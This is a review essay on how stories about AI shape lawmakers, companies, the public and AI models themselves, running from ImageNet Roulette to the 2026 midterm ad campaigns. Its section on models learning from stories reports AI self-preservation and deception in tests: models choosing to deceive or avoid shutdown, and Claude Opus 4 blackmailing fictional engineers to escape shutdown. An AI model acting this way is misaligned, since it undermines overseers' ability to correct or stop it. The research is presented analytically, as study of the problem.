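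Jacobson and colleagues conclude that legislators can agree about AI when the problem sounds new and general, but tend to follow their party when it sounds like an old dispute about race. Their survey of state legislators fits this conclusion. When asked whether AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern or would be easy to address, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans chose major concern. But 51% of Democrats and only 18% of Republicans thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits.

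If they are right, campaigners can attract votes from both parties with a vague story. But researchers can check and engineers can act on a more specific one, such as the claim that a program underestimates the needs of Black patients. Campaigners who choose vague stories could therefore make the debate more cooperative but less informative.

The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The researchers emailed 7,355 legislators, but only 129 answered the survey, and Republicans were over-represented. The four cases are all laws that passed, so they can't show which stories defeat a bill. Several triggers also changed at once. The second Illinois proposal introduced both the subject of race and a new duty for businesses, and Republicans may have objected to either.

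Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) find in *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* that younger, wealthier and Democratic-leaning states are leading on AI legislation.

### What legislators say about AI now

The largest recent study of legislative debate, *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026), covers stories about AI and work. Chueri and Törnberg collected 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026, and used a language model to find 5,317 that connect AI with work. The model and a human coder agreed on whether a speech was relevant for 97.8% of a test sample.

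Parties gave the topic of AI and work similar amounts of attention but described it differently. Radical-left politicians described AI as a threat to workers in about nine in ten of the speeches where they took a clear view. Conservative, liberal, Christian democratic and radical-right parties described it as an opportunity in 80 to 86% of theirs, and social democrats mentioned threat and opportunity about equally often. The radical right's position is surprising because earlier research found that workers at risk from automation are more likely to vote for it. Its politicians talk about national strength and the danger of falling behind, much as the mainstream right does.

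More than half of the policy responses in these speeches (55.2%) were about investing in AI or encouraging its use. Regulation and restriction made up 21.8%, training 20.6%, and compensation for people who lose out only 2.3%. This balance is surprising given that most people in the survey by Battiston and colleagues expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, although voters who want politicians to intervene may have investment in mind. Governing parties were more hopeful than opposition parties, as one would expect, since they are held responsible for the economy.

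American speeches leaned strongly towards opportunity, and the story of a race with China helps to explain why that view appeals in Washington. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a House Republican who said that "we are in an arms race with China for artificial intelligence". It finds the same priority in both parties, though Republicans use it to argue against regulation and Democrats say that well-designed rules can help innovation. In Schiff's data, the share of Congress's AI tweets about competition was already rising before 2020, from almost none to about a quarter, with no sign that legislators were following the public.

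Some of these stories come from industry, and legislators can drop the qualifications when they repeat them. Leach gives an example from the 2023 Senate hearings. Sam Altman told senators that AI might one day help to cure cancer but that current systems couldn't. At the next hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". He also dismissed a pause in development, saying "I don't think it's going to happen", which treats a decision that Congress could influence as something to predict.

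Leach's other examples are less convincing about who influenced whom. She pairs an executive from the chipmaker NVIDIA, who said that the AI genie was out of the bottle, with Senator Cory Booker, who used the same image. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and the executive at the third, and both may have been using a familiar phrase.

In September 2026 the existential-risk narrative suddenly reached Congress, after insiders at Anthropic warned that AI could end humanity. One House Democrat told Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, "We should absolutely act, and act with urgency." *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that dozens of lawmakers from both parties were promoting proposals to regulate AI models after years of limited action. This is a highly visible case of agenda-setting, and it happened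 much faster than anything in the tweet data.

eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026) describes little consensus in Congress on whether or how to intervene. Prior's *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings As Regulation Debate Erupts* (2026) reports that some Republicans were also increasingly sceptical about why industry leaders were issuing doomsday warnings about AI. Hanna and Bender had voiced the same suspicion three years earlier, on behalf of people harmed by software already in use.

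## What artworks, films and fiction have changed

Journalists have credited some artworks and films about AI with changing what researchers and companies do. Checking such a claim requires establishing what changed, when, and whether it would have changed without the artwork or film.

### ImageNet Roulette

In September 2019, people on Twitter began posting photographs of themselves that had been labelled by a program called ImageNet Roulette. Barber (2019) reports in *The Viral App That Labels You Isn't Quite What You Think* that the labels included "debtor", "rape suspect" and, for Black users, outdated racial terms. The artist Trevor Paglen and the researcher Kate Crawford had launched the program to show what an AI system learns from ImageNet, a database of 14 million images that helped make modern image recognition possible. In *ImageNet Roulette*, Paglen calls the program a provocation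 and says that classifying people this way is "unscientific at best, and deeply harmful at worst".

Researchers at Princeton and Stanford built ImageNet in 2009. They took its categories from WordNet, a database of English words begun in the 1980s, and paid online workers to check whether each picture matched its word. WordNet includes slurs and many words that no photograph can illustrate. For example, nobody can see from a face whether someone is in debt.

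On 17 September 2019 the ImageNet team announced that it would remove 600,040 images of people. Ruiz (2019), in *Leading online database to remove 600,000 images*, covered the news under a headline that linked the removal to the artwork. The team's own account, Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairer Datasets*, begins a year earlier:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2018 | The ImageNet team starts a review of its categories for people |
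| January 2019 | The team disables downloads of everything except the 1,000 categories used in its competition |
| August 2019 | The team submits a paper on the review to a conference |
| 12 September 2019 | Crawford and Paglen's exhibition opens in Milan, and ImageNet Roulette goes viral that month |
| 17 September 2019 | The team announces the removal |
| 27 September 2019 | The last day of ImageNet Roulette, which the artists say has "achieved its aims" |
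| March 2021 | The team announces that 2,702 of the 2,832 categories for people are gone from the website |

The viral program can't have caused a review that started a year earlier. In its post, the team doesn't mention the artwork and insists that the five researchers "initiated, conceptualized, and executed" the work. Their interest in the credit makes them less reliable witnesses, but outsiders confirm part of the chronology. Paglen told Barber he was surprised when much of the data vanished in January, and a graduate student who had asked the team for it that year got no reply.

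The artists may still have affected when the team published its work. The team released a summary five days after the exhibition opened, before its paper had passed peer review. Crawford and Paglen also thank one of the five researchers, Olga Russakovsky, in the essay that accompanies the project, so the two groups may have influenced each other in ways the dates don't show.

The evidence that the project attracted attention is much better. In Princeton's own news article, *Researchers devise approach to reduce biases in computer vision data sets*, Sharlach (2020) says it "brought increased attention" to the problem. Even Lyons (2020), a critic of the exhibition, grants in *Excavating "Excavating AI"* that it was having a substantial impact on discussion in the media and among some scholars. ImageNet Roulette also gave people a chance to see how a program had classified them, which the patients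 scored by the hospital algorithm never had.

Some of what they learned was misleading. Ruiz refers to the AI "used by ImageNet", but ImageNet is a collection of pictures, and the artists had trained the classifier themselves on its categories for people. The artwork drew attention to these categories, the most offensive part of ImageNet, but researchers rarely used them. Most systems built on ImageNet use the 1,000 competition categories, only three of which are for people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player), so the removal didn't affect those systems. Alexander Wong, a computer scientist who has studied the database, told Barber that about 15% of the pictures outside the "person" categories also contain people, and that biases in those pictures are more likely to have reached working products.

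The artists and the maintainers also disagreed about the remedy, as the tellers of the hospital story did. The maintainers wanted to repair the dataset, while Paglen thinks there is "no such thing as a neutral way of organizing information". Besides deleting slurs, the maintainers asked online workers how easily each remaining word brings a picture to mind. Sharlach reports that only 158 categories were both inoffensive and easy to picture. In effect, the maintainers had accepted much of Paglen's complaint that a photograph can't show many things about a person. Paglen objected to the removal of the data. He said that copies were probably still on computers around the world, and that taking down the original made its biases harder to study.

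### Joy Buolamwini's audit, poem and film

The ImageNet team cites as one reason for concern that face recognition makes more mistakes with some racial groups than with others. The team's source is a 2018 audit, *Gender Shades*, by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They ran 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from Africa and Europe through programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that guess a person's gender. The programs' error rates were as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

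Buolamwini, who is also a poet, released the video poem *AI, Ain't I a Woman?* in the same year. It shows such programs misreading the faces of famous Black women, including Sojourner Truth, whose best-known speech gave the poem its title. Shalini Kantayya's documentary *Coded Bias*, which follows Buolamwini's work, premiered at the Sundance Film Festival in January 2020 and reached Netflix in April 2021.

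Companies changed in two ways during these years. First, their programs improved. When Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated the audit in August 2018, the error rate for darker-skinned women had dropped by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points at all three companies from the first audit. They also tested two companies that weren't in the first audit, Amazon and Kairos, whose error rates for the same group were 31.4% and 22.5%. These two serve as a rough control group, which makes the evidence unusually good for a case history. It isn't conclusive, since nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos earlier and they might have been improving too. But it suggests that companies fix a fault faster after someone measures it and names them publicly. The film didn't exist yet, so it can't have contributed. The poem might have, but it came out months after the audit, when the companies already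 knew about the problem.

The second change came in June 2020. Within four days, IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition, Amazon suspended police use of its program for a year, and Microsoft said it wouldn't sell to American police forces until there was a federal law. By then, *Coded Bias* had been shown at festivals but was not yet on Netflix. A police officer had murdered George Floyd on 25 May, and the protests that spread across the United States are the best explanation for the timing. Two years of work by Buolamwini and others probably helps explain why the companies responded by restricting facial recognition in particular, because it had already connected the technology with racial injustice.

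Because the artist also carried out the audit, the effects of her poem can't be separated from those of the audit. She may have needed both, the audit to persuade engineers and the poem to persuade people who would never read an audit, but nobody has tested this. IBM also responded to criticism of its software in a way she is unlikely to have wanted. To make face recognition fairer, it assembled nearly a million photographs from the website Flickr without asking the people in them.

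### The artworks nobody writes about

Both cases are famous partly because something changed at about the time they appeared, so they are a poor guide to what artworks usually do. Survivorship bias is the mistake of judging a whole group by its successes because the failures are no longer visible. Suppose artists make 500 works about AI in a year, none of which has any effect, and companies change 20 policies that year for unrelated reasons. A few of the works will happen to be shown shortly before a related change. Journalists will write about those, and scholars will later collect them as examples. Nobody will write about the rest, so a reader of the published cases will conclude that art about AI is often effective.

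One remedy is to choose the works before anyone knows what effect they had. The Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, did something close to this when it hired the research group Harmony Labs to test works it had funded. The results, reported in *A Healthy Narrative for Artificial Intelligence*, were mostly disappointing for Mozilla, which makes them especially useful.

### Mozilla tests three works it paid for

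Mozilla wanted to change the dominant narrative about AI, so Harmony Labs first identified the narratives people held. A program grouped thousands of answers to a Mozilla survey by shared ideas and emotions, and people then read and named the groups. In "Tool of Tyranny", governments and companies use AI to spy on everyone else. In "Robot Overlords", AI has a mind of its own and people lose control. In "Augmented Intelligence", AI is a tool that people make and control, with real benefits and real risks. All three also appeared in a separate analysis of more than 7,000 news articles. "Augmented Intelligence" was closest to Mozilla's aims and became the one to promote.

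The researchers then showed people either a video of one of three works or something neutral, and asked them questions that distinguish the narratives. *In Event of Moon Disaster* is a faked broadcast in which President Nixon announces that the first astronauts on the Moon will not return. *Deep Reckonings* uses similar techniques to fake a video of Brett Kavanaugh apologizing for his actions. *TheirTube* shows people what YouTube recommends to other kinds of users.

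None of the three works moved people measurably closer to the target narrative. Only about 9% of participants, and 14% of those in technical jobs, gave the "healthy" answer to every question. All three made people more inclined to think AI would make the world worse, and this effect was statistically significant for the two faked videos. *Deep Reckonings* also moved people significantly towards "Robot Overlords".

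That last result is relevant to the distraction hypothesis. *Deep Reckonings* is about a present danger, realistic fake video, yet people who saw it became more worried that humans would lose control of AI. Concern spread from a present harm to a future one, the opposite direction to the one Hoes and Gilardi saw in their first study. People may separate the two kinds of danger less than campaigners do.

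Harmony Labs also reports that all three works increased the belief that governments can regulate AI effectively, though it doesn't describe this effect as significant. It concludes that the works taught people a more frightening story in which action is still possible. This is a reasonable reading, but Harmony Labs is reinterpreting a failure as a partial success after seeing the results. As it points out, Mozilla hadn't chosen the works to promote the target narrative, so the test can't show that art made for that purpose would fail too.

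Mozilla's target was a "healthy" view of AI, which meant saying that humans control AI, and not that AI could develop a mind of its own and control humans. Mozilla was therefore measuring agreement with its own view, as FrameWorks did when it counted reassurance as a success. Someone who trusts AI less after watching a convincing fake of a president may have learned something true.

### Artists' own complaint about AI

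Artists have also told a story about what AI does to them. A December 2022 survey on image generators by Brewer and colleagues tested how the public responds to it. The survey used real tweets, each shown to about 200 people. In one, a company founder insisted that AI art is real art. In another, the artist R. J. Palmer wrote that he was "extremely concerned". The survey also used a CNN headline about artists furious that companies had trained AI on their work, and a *New York Times* headline covering both sides of a dispute about an AI-made picture that had won a prize at the Colorado State Fair.

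| Tweet | Change in support for AI art (0–4 scale) | Change in belief that AI steals artists' styles and jobs (0–4 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| "Real art" | +0.23* | −0.14 |
| Artist's concern | −0.28* | +0.18 |
| Artists' outrage | −0.16 | +0.01 |
| Both sides | −0.08 | +0.01 |

*\* Statistically significant at the 5% level.*

A tweet from a worried artist lowered support by about a quarter of a point, and one from an enthusiast raised it by nearly as much. The two-sided headline made no clear difference, as expected if the two frames cancelled out. This is slightly better evidence of cancelling than the 2021 experiment with pictures of the Terminator, because each side had a measurable effect when shown alone. But the headline was about cheating in a competition and didn't contain the same two messages as the tweets, which may be why its effect was small.

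Neither set of tweets clearly changed beliefs about theft and jobs compared with the group that saw none, although the two groups that saw opposite tweets ended up 0.32 points apart. The article's text reports this difference backwards, as if praise for AI art had made people more worried about theft, but its table shows the reverse. Views across the whole sample were mixed, with 45% agreeing that AI images can be real art and 50% rejecting letting them compete against human art.

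In this survey, people who watched more science fiction were more supportive of AI art, but they also believed slightly more strongly that AI harms artists, by 0.21 points among the most frequent viewers. This doesn't fit a common complaint among the experts Chubb and colleagues interviewed, that science fiction simply makes people afraid. However, the artist's tweet reduced support more among frequent viewers. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) followed the same Americans over several months in 2020 and found that watching science fiction predicted a change in their support for AI only in combination with other habits, such as reading technology news. Films may matter mainly because they give people a picture to attach to whatever they hear next.

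### How documentaries make AI sound

A documentary can also tell a story through its soundtrack, which viewers are less likely to notice and question. Chubb and Beer (2023), in *Establishing counterpoints in the sonic framing of AI narratives*, studied ten documentaries about AI, including *Coded Bias*, and interviewed five people who had worked on the sound of such films. They borrow the idea of counterpoint from music, where two or more independent melodies sound at once, and treat the human and the machine as the two melodies. They then describe four ways of combining them:

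- **Matching voices.** Human and machine each have their own sound, and the two stay separate. A robot on screen, for example, speaks in a monotone with electronic glitches.
- **The dominant line.** One sound takes over and tells viewers what to feel. In the BBC's *Hyper Evolution*, rising strings and a distorted cello accompany robots that have replaced workers in a factory.
- **Being offset.** Contrasting sounds follow or interrupt each other. The same series gives a humanlike Japanese robot gentle strings, then switches to a pounding synthesizer for Western fears of such machines.
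- **Pronounced mixing.** The sounds blend until listeners can't tell them apart. One designer used recordings of insects to accompany images of neurons in the brain.

Chubb and Beer favour sound that avoids a simple choice between hope and fear. The fourth type probably comes closest, and one designer told them he wanted listeners not to know "where the machine starts". Yet blurring that boundary is also a narrative about AI, and it could mislead viewers about a program that simply sorts loan applications. Viewers also can't tell from an eerie drone or a cheerful cello whether the narrator's claims are true.

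The four types describe what film-makers do, but there is little evidence of how the types affect audiences. One interviewee called sound design "one of the most powerful elements" of a film, but sound designers have good reason to think so. Chubb and Beer acknowledge that studies have reached different conclusions about how much background music affects what people think of a subject. According to XR Stories' *AI, What's that Sound?*, Chubb has also interviewed members of the public about the music in these films. A useful and easy next step would be an experiment in which researchers play the same scene to different groups with different soundtracks.

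### When AI models learn from stories about AI

Stories about AI may now influence how AI systems behave. Companies train language models on enormous quantities of text, including novels, film summaries, news and research papers about machines that deceive their makers. A model trained on many such accounts, and then told that it is an AI, might behave like the AIs in them, so accounts written to warn about deceptive AI could make deception more likely.

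*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training models from scratch on different texts. The models were small by current standards, with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) each. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more learned from the ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced difficult choices. The AI chose badly in one model's documents, for example by deceiving people or avoiding shutdown, and chose well in the other's.

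The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and gave it thousands of situations, each with two possible actions, one of them "misaligned", meaning contrary to what its developers would want. They had based the invented documents on only some of these situations, to test whether what the models learned would carry over to the others.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
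|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect, which carried over to situations the documents didn't cover. The bad examples seemed to have much less effect unless they came late in training. With them, the model chose the misaligned option 51% of the time, about what random choice between two options would give. The figure rose to 74%, and to 68% in the other situations, when Tice and colleagues added the bad examples only in the last 1% of training.

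Companies also train a model further before releasing it, to make it helpful and safe. After a basic version of this training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read good examples made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Surprisingly, the model that had read bad examples throughout its training now also did better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct later, but they haven't established this. They trained each model only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The models were also only choosing between two written options, which is very different from acting in the world.

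This doesn't show that science fiction is to blame, because the filter removed news and research along with novels, and most of the invented documents read like short articles. The researchers also tried actual stories, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, which worked much less well than the targeted documents. Most of a novel is plot and scenery, and a small model may learn little from a friendly AI character about whether to resist being shut down.

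Anthropic has had more success with fiction. In its tests, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, blackmailed fictional engineers in up to 96% of runs to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to correct this. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes the researchers' view that the model "most likely learned" such behaviour "through science fiction stories". The public version, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, reports an experiment in which the model was trained further on documents about the principles Anthropic wants its models to follow and on stories about AIs behaving admirably. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

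Because Anthropic used the two together, the result can't show how much the stories contributed. IFLScience quotes the researchers as saying they "remain uncertain about what exactly is required" for stories to help. The evidence against science fiction is also indirect. When Anthropic repeated its later safety training on a smaller model, the bad behaviour hardly decreased, so the company inferred that it came from the text the model was first trained on. That text also includes crime novels, court reports and other writing about blackmail. A company has an interest in blaming novelists for what its product does, although Anthropic also admits that its own training failed to correct the problem.

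None of this gives developers a good reason to ask novelists or campaigners for more cheerful stories, because developers can write good examples themselves and add them to the training data. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, adding such examples worked far better than removing discussion of AI, and the model that received them was also trained on all the ordinary warnings.

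## Campaigns and polls: paid messages, insiders' warnings and public opinion

Companies and well-funded campaign groups can buy an audience for their messages about AI, while an artist who makes a work about it depends on strangers to share it. In 2026, AI companies, their critics and hundreds of candidates in the American midterm elections all paid to reach audiences. Polls that year found that most Americans were worried about the technology.

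### Build American AI and Meta

Build American AI is a non-profit offshoot of Leading the Future, a super PAC that backs candidates friendly to the AI industry. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it works independently of the candidates. According to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025), Build American AI planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising by the following spring. It wanted federal rules for AI instead of different rules in each state. The heads of Leading the Future promised to challenge "misinformation" from "ideological groups".

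Axios' *AI advocacy group touts 500,000 supporters* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the group said it had 500,000 "grassroots advocates", who were calling congressional offices and signing petitions. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on online ads to collect the names, or about a dollar each. The ads asked people to help the American industry "beat China". Some sounded like calls for regulation ("Congress must act now"), but the group's draft letter for supporters asks legislators to "clear away unnecessary regulations". Many of the supporters are probably real people, but someone who responded to the ads hasn't necessarily agreed to what the letter says.

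In August the group turned to data centres, the warehouses of computers that AI runs on. It had about $50 million in cash and started in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). It argued that the US should build what it needs to lead the world in AI while protecting communities and the environment. One of its posts begins "Data centers are not evil", as quoted in a newsletter article hostile to the campaign, *The propaganda campaign to convince you to love data centers* (Ecarma, 2026).

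Wilkins (2026) notes in *Billionaires Pouring Money Into Ads* that the group hasn't said how much the campaign will cost, and quotes its complaint to Bloomberg about "the loudest and most extreme voices". But an August survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 61% of American adults opposed new data centres near them, so that view isn't extreme, even if it is mistaken.

Meta, the owner of Facebook, began its campaign earlier, spending about $6.4 million in late 2025 on television ads in Washington and eight state capitals, according to Techstrong IT. The New York Times' *Meta Campaigns to Change Opinions on Data Centers* (2026) describes one ad that shows a diner, a farm and a high school football field in Altoona, Iowa, while a voice-over praises what a data centre did for the local economy. The choice of capitals suggests that Meta wanted to reach legislators at least as much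 as people who might live near data centres.

In July 2026 Meta released a film about AI in general. It shows concerts, snowboarding and laughing children while a narrator says the company is "betting on people" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *‘Call us whatever the hell you want’*). Media scholar Mara Einstein told Osmonbekov that the film doesn't address how AI will affect the people who use Meta's platforms. Hall (2026) says in *Meta bets on people in a wildly optimistic AI promo* that Meta is paying to show the film as well as posting it.

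According to 24matins' *L’IA de Meta fait rêver dans les slogans, moins dans les preuves* (2026), a Meta spokesperson described the film as part of a wider effort to offer a counter-narrative. The term is fair, because Meta is contesting a gloomy story about AI that many people now repeat. But the writers who developed the idea of counter-narratives were thinking of people silenced by the dominant story, whereas Meta can buy airtime in nine cities.

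### Election ads that leave out AI

*Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports that Leading the Future's network has received $125 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders. The network passed $20 million each to a super PAC that courts Democrats and one that courts Republicans. Its main opponent, Public First Action, which wants safety rules for AI, has received $40 million from Anthropic and also funds one super PAC for each party.

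Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the ads often don't mention AI. Leading the Future funded one ad praising a Democrat in Utah who "fought back against MAGA" and another praising a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Public First Action's groups also adjusted their tone on Donald Trump to suit their target voters. These sponsors apparently want friendly legislators and don't much mind which messages get them elected. If their candidates win, the result won't show that voters accepted either side's story about AI.

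Ads about data centres were easier to recognize. An NPR analysis in MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) put spending on them at more than $45 million between January and August in races for governor, the House and the Senate. Republicans spent about $22 million and Democrats about $21 million. Both parties' ads said much the same thing, that data centres get tax breaks and raise electricity bills, and that the candidate would stand up to them. A group backing Byron Donalds, the Republican candidate for governor of Florida, spent over $2.5 million on an ad promising protection from data centres that "jack up utility rates". In Wisconsin, a group backing the Democrat David Crowley spent $634,795 on a similar promise.

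Two months later the balance had changed. Otterbein and Thompson (2026), in *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war*, cite figures from the ad-tracking firm AdImpact showing that Democrats had spent $140 million on the general election, Republicans $28 million and independents $5 million. The two counts don't measure a trend exactly, because the earlier one included primaries. More than half of the Republican money in that count went to Georgia, where several ads attacked a Republican who lost his party's runoff in June. Republicans can use data centers against each other in a primary, but that message is harder to use in November, when their president is urging states to keep building.

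AdImpact could not identify any ad that made an overtly positive case for data centres. But a count of election ads might miss positive messages from Meta, whose television ads came before the election year, and from Build American AI, which had said it was concentrating on issues rather than races. Still, positive messages seem to have been scarce among candidates. *AI Data Centers Emerge as a Hot Topic for Political Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that more than 700 candidates had run digital ads about data centres by September.

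The data-centre story is part of the immediate-harms narrative, but an unusual part, because AI hardly appears in it. The victims are people who pay electricity bills. A voter could accept the whole story and still use a chatbot daily, or want one to diagnose her illness. Some of the ads also assign blame loosely. Supporters of the Ohio Democrat Sherrod Brown called his Senate opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers", although one expert told NPR that the federal government has little say over permits. There was a better reason for the charge in Husted's case, since he had championed data centres as Ohio's lieutenant governor.

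### Eighty influencers and a tracking address

In November 2026, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reported that someone had probably paid more than 80 influencers on X to promote articles about AI. Model Republic's publisher, The Midas Project, campaigns on AI companies' conduct, so it had a motive to find such a scheme.

Readers can check its method. An influencer's post contained an ordinary-looking short link, which redirected instantly through another address, mycreator.studio, with a code for the influencer and the campaign, before opening the article. Many of the final web addresses listed "urban_legend" as the source of the visitor. Urban Legend is a marketing company that pays influencers for each click or sign-up. In 2022, *WIRED* identified another address the company used, and links from that address also went through mycreator.studio.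 One influencer who shared more than a hundred tracked links also posted an invitation to join Urban Legend and become "a paid influencer".

Model Republic found at least two dozen AI campaigns, each promoting a different article. The most common themes were that Anthropic and OpenAI are "woke" and that Nvidia should be free to sell its chips to China. Only three of the articles were cautionary. Most posts contained no sign that anyone had paid for them.

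This is strong evidence that Urban Legend ran the campaigns but weaker evidence about who hired it. One post was labeled as an ad and named Build American AI. For others, Model Republic infers a connection from who wrote an article or whose interests it served, but Nvidia could benefit from an article without having paid to promote it. Urban Legend declined to comment. Some campaigns attacked OpenAI, whose president helps fund the network behind Build American AI, so the posts can't all represent a single industry position. Model Republic also doesn't give a total for the payments.

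The story has little independent confirmation. Radauskas (2026) covered it for Cybernews the next day in *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics*, using "allegedly" in the summary. *WIRED*'s reporting is independent, but it was published years before these articles and covered the company's general business. Model Republic has put its data online, so another newsroom could repeat the tracing.

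### Safety groups, workers and neighbours

The Future of Life Institute, the group behind the pause letter, launched an advertising campaign called Protect What's Human in February 2026. Hardin (2026), in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, says it could cost up to $8 million and would start in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Cardinal & Pine (2026) puts North Carolina's share at $1.2 million and says the campaign calls for "commonsense safety standards" to protect relationships, values and jobs. The institute's stated purpose, quoted by Combs (2026) in *'Protect what's human'*, includes steering technology away from "extreme large-scale risks", but it evidently decided that family and work would be a better opening for the campaign than catastrophe.

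A month later the institute published a poll, *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026), in which more than eight in ten of 1,004 likely voters backed human oversight of AI. Respondents chose between opposing statements, which the institute summarizes as a choice between a "pro-human" future and a race to replace people. Few people want to be replaced, so this is an easy choice. A harder question would be how long they'd wait for a new medicine in exchange for more oversight.

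Safety groups pay influencers too. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), all the videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British non-profit, got just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator got 1.6 million, and an episode of the science programme *SciShow* that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million. One of the titles, "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You", is no more measured than Meta's messages.

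The physicist and YouTuber Sabine Hossenfelder says somebody offered her money to tell viewers that AI will kill them. Her account appears in *I Was Offered Money to Tell You AI Will Kill Us* (Worrall, 2026), on a website best known for disputing climate science. One person's story on such a site is weak evidence of how common these offers are, but ControlAI's openly sponsored videos make such an offer plausible.

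Workers have less to spend on publicity than companies do, and some have gone to court, where their claims will have to withstand cross-examination, unlike those in an advertisement. In July 2026 Meta employees sued the company, alleging that it used AI in laying off 8,000 people and that the layoffs disproportionately affected staff on medical, parental or family leave. Osmonbekov mentions the case as background to Meta's film.

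Local opponents of data centres were effective before most of the election ads existed. Rijo (2026) gives the total in the title of *Local opposition blocked or delayed $156bn of data centre projects in 2025*. This sum overstates what residents stopped, because a delayed project may still go ahead. Since the opposition came first, the candidates who bought ads in 2026 were at least partly following their voters. In *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*, Levy (2026) also describes opposition that grew in communities and then changed the election.

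Defenders of the industry have instead blamed foreign influence for opposition to data centres. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) reports that X had found about 200 accounts, out of 200,000 in a suspected Chinese network, posting against American data centres. So few accounts can't explain the views of a majority of American adults. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an operation on the same subject and reports "no evidence of meaningful breakout beyond its own activity". OpenAI needs data centres and would have had reason to exaggerate the operation's importance, so this finding carries some weight.

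People trying to find out who paid for a message meet different obstacles on each side:

| Sponsor | What people can find out |
|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Election filings list its donors, but the ads carry the names of the super PACs it funds |
| Build American AI | The law doesn't require it to name donors; filings show $500,000 from Leading the Future by the end of 2025 |
| Public First Action | The law doesn't require it to name donors; Anthropic announced its own gift |
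| Future of Life Institute | It announced the Protect What's Human campaign and its maximum cost |
| Whoever hired Urban Legend | Almost nothing, since most posts don't say they are ads |

Transformer points out that Public First Action presents itself as fighting "Big Tech" although its only disclosed donor, Anthropic, is one of the largest AI companies. A reader who knew that might still agree with the group's proposals, but would want to ask which of them would cost Anthropic less than its competitors.

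### Warnings from inside the companies

Some of the year's most influential messages cost nothing to broadcast. *AISN #81* (September 2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that month, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The newsletter is published by the Center for AI Safety, which organized the 2023 statement on extinction and is sympathetic to such warnings. Coxon's resignation prompted the alarm in Congress.

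The newsletter also reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, though he judged current models low-risk. So a senior researcher who stayed also considers the danger serious, and the disagreement may be mostly about whether people who fear it should be building the systems.

By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026). In late November Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at both companies doubted that anyone could safely release the companies' strongest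 internal models. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back. Both companies made promises about their conduct, but neither called the fear unfounded in the replies Axios reported.

Insiders' warnings are a counter-narrative to the companies' claim that they can be trusted with AI. Critics like Hanna and Bender distrust the warnings because they don't challenge the claim that the technology is enormously powerful. The suspicion that the warnings are hidden marketing is more plausible for an executive than for someone who has quit. Insiders can know how their companies work, but nobody has inside knowledge of whether humanity will survive. Robinson, for example, is well placed to know how OpenAI wrote its safety reports, and an outside assessor with access to the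 records could check what he says.

Osmonbekov reports that AI executives Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walked back predictions about lost jobs as their companies prepared to sell shares to the public. Altman said he was "delighted" to have been wrong about how quickly entry-level office jobs would disappear. If frightening and reassuring forecasts both attract investors, knowing a company's interests doesn't help anyone decide which forecast to believe.

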